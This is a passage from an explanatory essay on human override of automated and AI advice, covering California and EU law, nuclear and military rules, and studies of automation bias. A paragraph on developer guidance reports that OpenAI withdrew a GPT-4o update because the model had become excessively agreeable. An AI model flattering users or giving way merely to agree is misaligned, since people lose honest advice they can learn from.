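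Two California bills on clinicians' judgement and AI reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. He signed AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when their judgement differed from the software's.

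The California Nurses Association co-sponsored AB 2575, which National Nurses United presented as a right to override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation. Opponents replied in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that health care providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. But Allegheny County's risk score is also only advisory, and some of the workers who used it still felt pressure not to disagree with it too often.

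The bill covered clinicians who relied on the software as well as those who rejected its advice. A law that protected only overrides could push a nervous clinician into rejecting good advice. The April version also required employers to give staff a written notice explaining how the system works and what its limits are, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

Another provision would have barred developers, and hospitals that deployed the software, from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician had failed to override it, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Without such a rule, a nurse could be disciplined for overriding the software and blamed in court for not overriding it.

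The two protections might have had opposite effects on her willingness to override. In the earlier threshold for overriding, *B* / (*A* + *B*), protection from retaliation lowers *B*, the penalty for a needless override, which makes her more willing to override. If the lawsuit provision shifted some of the blame for wrongful compliance onto the developer, it would lower *A*, the penalty for wrongful compliance, and make her less willing. The provision may still be fair to nurses even if it has that effect.

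According to Holland & Knight, Newsom thought the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical and that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both seem like real problems. An employer can nearly always find a second reason for disciplining someone, and it is hard to tell whether a hospital punished someone for an override or for bad medicine without being able to judge the care. Newsom still praised the bill's goals and asked the legislature to return to them.

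He also signed SB 947, which applies to employers generally from July 2027. It bars them from disciplining or dismissing someone on the basis of software output alone and requires a human to corroborate the decision with other evidence. That may help a nurse whom software has flagged as a poor performer, but a manager who dislikes her overrides can supply the other evidence.

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require health care employers to let professionals promptly override an AI output whenever they judge that this is appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. They could not punish a proper override with a worse schedule, a poor review or a lost promotion. Penalties would reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations,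 and workers could also sue.

A legal protection of this kind addresses ICAO's "management pressure", but it would do little for a nurse who has not noticed the mistake. An Illinois General Assembly bill, *HB4804*, would help more with that. It would give registered nurses training in an AI system's known failure modes, and access to the data and key factors behind recommendations used in direct patient care.

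None of these proposals comes with evidence that it would make clinicians more likely to reject bad advice. If the California bill had not been vetoed, researchers could have tested its effect by comparing hospitals there with hospitals in other states before and after it became law.

### Teaching clinicians to speak up

Hospitals have also borrowed from aviation's CRM training. TeamSTEPPS, a programme developed by two US government departments, teaches staff the two-challenge rule and a graded script in which a nurse first says that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue.

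Training people to speak up has had mixed results. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and her colleagues reported that 40 trainee anaesthetists challenged their seniors more often and more effectively after a lesson on the two-challenge rule. Daniel Raemer and his colleagues ran a stricter test, published in 2016, with 71 fully trained anaesthetists. They randomly assigned them to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. The workshop made no detectable difference to how often or how well the anaesthetists spoke up.

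Perhaps habits are harder to change after years of practice. Both studies were about people challenging other people, so they apply to automation mainly when a nurse needs a doctor's approval to reject an alert.

### The European Union's AI Act

European Union law requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and notice when something has gone wrong. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely.

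Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness alone is unlikely to help much, since the students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong instructions even though they knew the aid could be wrong.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore block a match by declining to confirm it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores. If the aim is to make disagreement easier, the European rule is much better, though it does not apply to police or border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

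The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A generous reading of "support" would include backing an overseer who rejects an output, but the article does not forbid punishing her for it, so she would have to rely on employment law for protection. The organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on the system, those logs could show how often each overseer disagreed with its outputs.

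These rules do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether they work in practice. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists separately, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Both dates are later than the original ones.

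An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the job those policies give them. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended a similar change for Europe.

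### Nuclear power

In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a policy statement that lists nine traits of a good safety culture. One is a "questioning attitude", which means avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions to find discrepancies. Another is an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The statement sets expectations and is not a regulation, but separate federal rules forbid nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns.

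A questioning attitude should help operators notice that something is wrong, and perhaps say so, but it does not mean that they should override automation more often. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling system started automatically, as it should have. The operators cut back the flow because a misleading water-level reading had convinced them that the system held too much water. The reactor was actually losing water, and part of its core melted.

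Operators of US reactors can start a protective action, such as an emergency shutdown, by hand. But under a technical standard that the NRC has incorporated into its rules, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, and operators must act deliberately to return the system to normal. This makes it easier to override the automation to start a protective action than to stop one.

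US nuclear plant operators may also depart from their plant's licence conditions in an emergency. Regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows this when the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the conditions is immediately apparent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the approval must come from a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank. A newer version for advanced reactors, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), also accepts approval from a "generally licensed reactor operator".

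The regulation covers departures from written limits, which may or may not involve overruling a machine. But it shows how an industry can authorise disobedience in advance, by defining when it is allowed and who can decide. A junior operator who sees the need must still persuade a senior one, so an authority gradient could delay the decision.

The plant must also tell the NRC within an hour that it has used this emergency authority. In principle, this requirement could discourage people from using it. That probably matters less than in a hospital, because such emergencies are extremely rare and the alternative may be a radioactive release.

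There is some indirect evidence that culture plays a role. For a 2014 paper, Stephanie Morrow and her colleagues surveyed almost 2,900 workers at 63 US nuclear plants and found that plants with better safety culture scores also performed better on several measures, but good management may explain both. The study did not test whether operators with a more questioning attitude were better at overruling a faulty system.

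### After the Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

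John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the problem after the shootings, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a human in the control loop offers little protection without the expertise to judge what the system is doing. He thought Patriot training had relied too heavily on routine drills. Repeatedly practising the correct sequence of buttons may not teach a crew what to do with a doubtful radar track.

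The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department did not set a single appropriate level of judgment, so the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. For systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass attack, it can be enough for operators to be able to stop an engagement.

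Letting a weapon fire unless its operator objects is sensible when missiles arrive faster than people can assess them, but it puts operators in the position where they are most likely to defer, with only seconds to notice a mistake and object. An operator who wrongly stops an engagement may also let a real missile through, so the threshold for overriding the weapon could be closer to a pilot's threshold for overriding a collision-avoidance command than an autothrottle.

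The directive gives the operator no personal protection. Soldiers must follow lawful orders, and one who holds fire has to rely on the rules of engagement and on his commander's judgement afterwards. The directive does require realistic testing of weapons before the military uses them. Most test results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether operators now stop more mistaken engagements.

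### What AI developers ask of their assistants

Developers partly control how easy it feels to reject an AI assistant's advice, because they can train the assistant to admit doubt or to argue. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents about how they want their models to behave.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey no more confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. If Claude thinks a user is making a mistake, it should raise the concern and then respect the user's decision. It should also own up to its mistakes.

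In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. It also tells its models to voice concerns about a user's plan but leave the choice to the user.

An assistant that welcomes correction can become too agreeable. If it gives in to every objection, users can't learn from its response whether they were right. OpenAI's guidance also asks models not to flatter users or change their position merely to agree with them. OpenAI had already published this guidance when, in April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively agreeable. These documents are therefore better evidence of what a company wants than of what its product does.

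Expressing uncertainty helps only if the assistant does it more often when it is wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If it hedges on eight of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, then 31 per cent of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the others, so users know which answers to check. If it hedges on everything, they soon learn to ignore the warning.

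In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and her colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. These results support both companies' guidance, though the participants risked nothing by disagreeing.

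Neither document can do much to help an employee whose manager expects her to follow the assistant, because Anthropic can train Claude to respect her judgement but can't make her employer respect it.

### Making people decide first

Designers have tried changing when people see the machine's advice. The simplest method is to have people record their own answer first. If the machine's answer differs, they at least know that they disagreed with it.

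In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether changing an interface could make people rely less on wrong AI advice. The 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI recommended replacements, some of them wrong. One version of the interface asked people to decide before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, the three versions reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately.

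However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the people who most need them may benefit least.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a different drawback in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, as it did with Deutsch and Gerard's students. They did not take longer overall, despite the extra step.

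*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, suggests that the order in which clinicians and an AI system give their opinions may matter less when the system's advice is good. Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Some saw the system's opinion before giving their own and others gave theirs first. In both groups, the system then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians who saw the system's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Because the researchers did not plant errors in the system's advice, the trial is weaker evidence on whether deciding first protects clinicians from bad advice than on whether it makes them miss the benefit of good advice.

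Explanations are a popular alternative, and the FDA's guidance depends on them. Kim and colleagues tested them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A doctor may therefore gain more from seeing the test results behind a recommendation than from reading a fluent argument for it.

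These remedies are mainly meant for people who don't check the advice or who believe it too easily. They could also help someone who doubts the machine but hesitates to say so, since a recorded first answer gives her something to defend. But if her employer keeps the record, it will show every time she disagreed with the machine and was wrong.

### When every override needs a reason

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about an alert indicating that one of her patients might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause similar blood counts. Hospital rules called for a blood test. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood.

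This is only one nurse's account, but it is a clear case of compliance despite doubt. Beebe had noticed the conflict, judged the alert to be wrong and had a formal way to reject it. She complied because the hospital had made overriding the software risky for her, not because she was in awe of it.

Even a requirement to write down a reason can have this effect. Let *c* be the cost to the operator of justifying an override, in time and trouble. She pays it whether or not the override was right, so the earlier threshold becomes:

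*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit if she follows the system when it is wrong, and 1 unit if she overrides it when it is right. She should then override whenever the system is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If paperwork adds a loss of 0.2 units to every override, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. If it adds a loss of 1 unit, she should never override, even though she is still allowed to.

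A trial in 47 US medical practices shows how strongly a request for reasons can affect doctors. Daniella Meeker and her colleagues (2016) tried to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics don't help. In some practices, software prompted doctors to justify each such prescription in writing and added the answer to the patient's record. In others, doctors received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers.

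| | Unjustified prescribing at the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell everywhere, but significantly further with either intervention. This was a success because the guidelines correctly advised against those prescriptions. When a machine's advice is wrong, the same methods could discourage doctors from rejecting it.

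Counting overrides can also penalise people for being right. Suppose a hospital reviews any nurse who rejects more than 8 per cent of a system's recommendations. The system is wrong for 4 per cent of patients overall, but for 12 per cent of patients on the leukaemia ward. A leukaemia nurse who never makes a mistake will reject 12 per cent and come under review. To avoid it, she has to go along with a third of the errors she finds. A nurse who accepts everything will never attract attention. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

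Some employers have set much tighter limits. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted its staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage, but a 1 per cent target leaves employees almost no room to depart from its predictions.

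The U.S. Senate bill seems to have been written with this in mind. It covers staff at health insurers as well as hospitals, and would bar employers from sharing override data about identifiable professionals, except with patients in connection with their care or in legal proceedings. Employers could still review how the AI system performs. This is a sensible compromise, because override counts help identify bad software. If nurses on one ward reject 40 per cent of a system's recommendations, somebody should look at the system. But the ban is on sharing the data, so it may not affect a supervisor who already has access to it.

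A hospital could instead review a random sample of all decisions, including those in which staff accepted the system's advice. Reviewers would then be as likely to catch advice that was wrongly accepted as advice that was needlessly overridden, and a nurse would not attract attention just by disagreeing.
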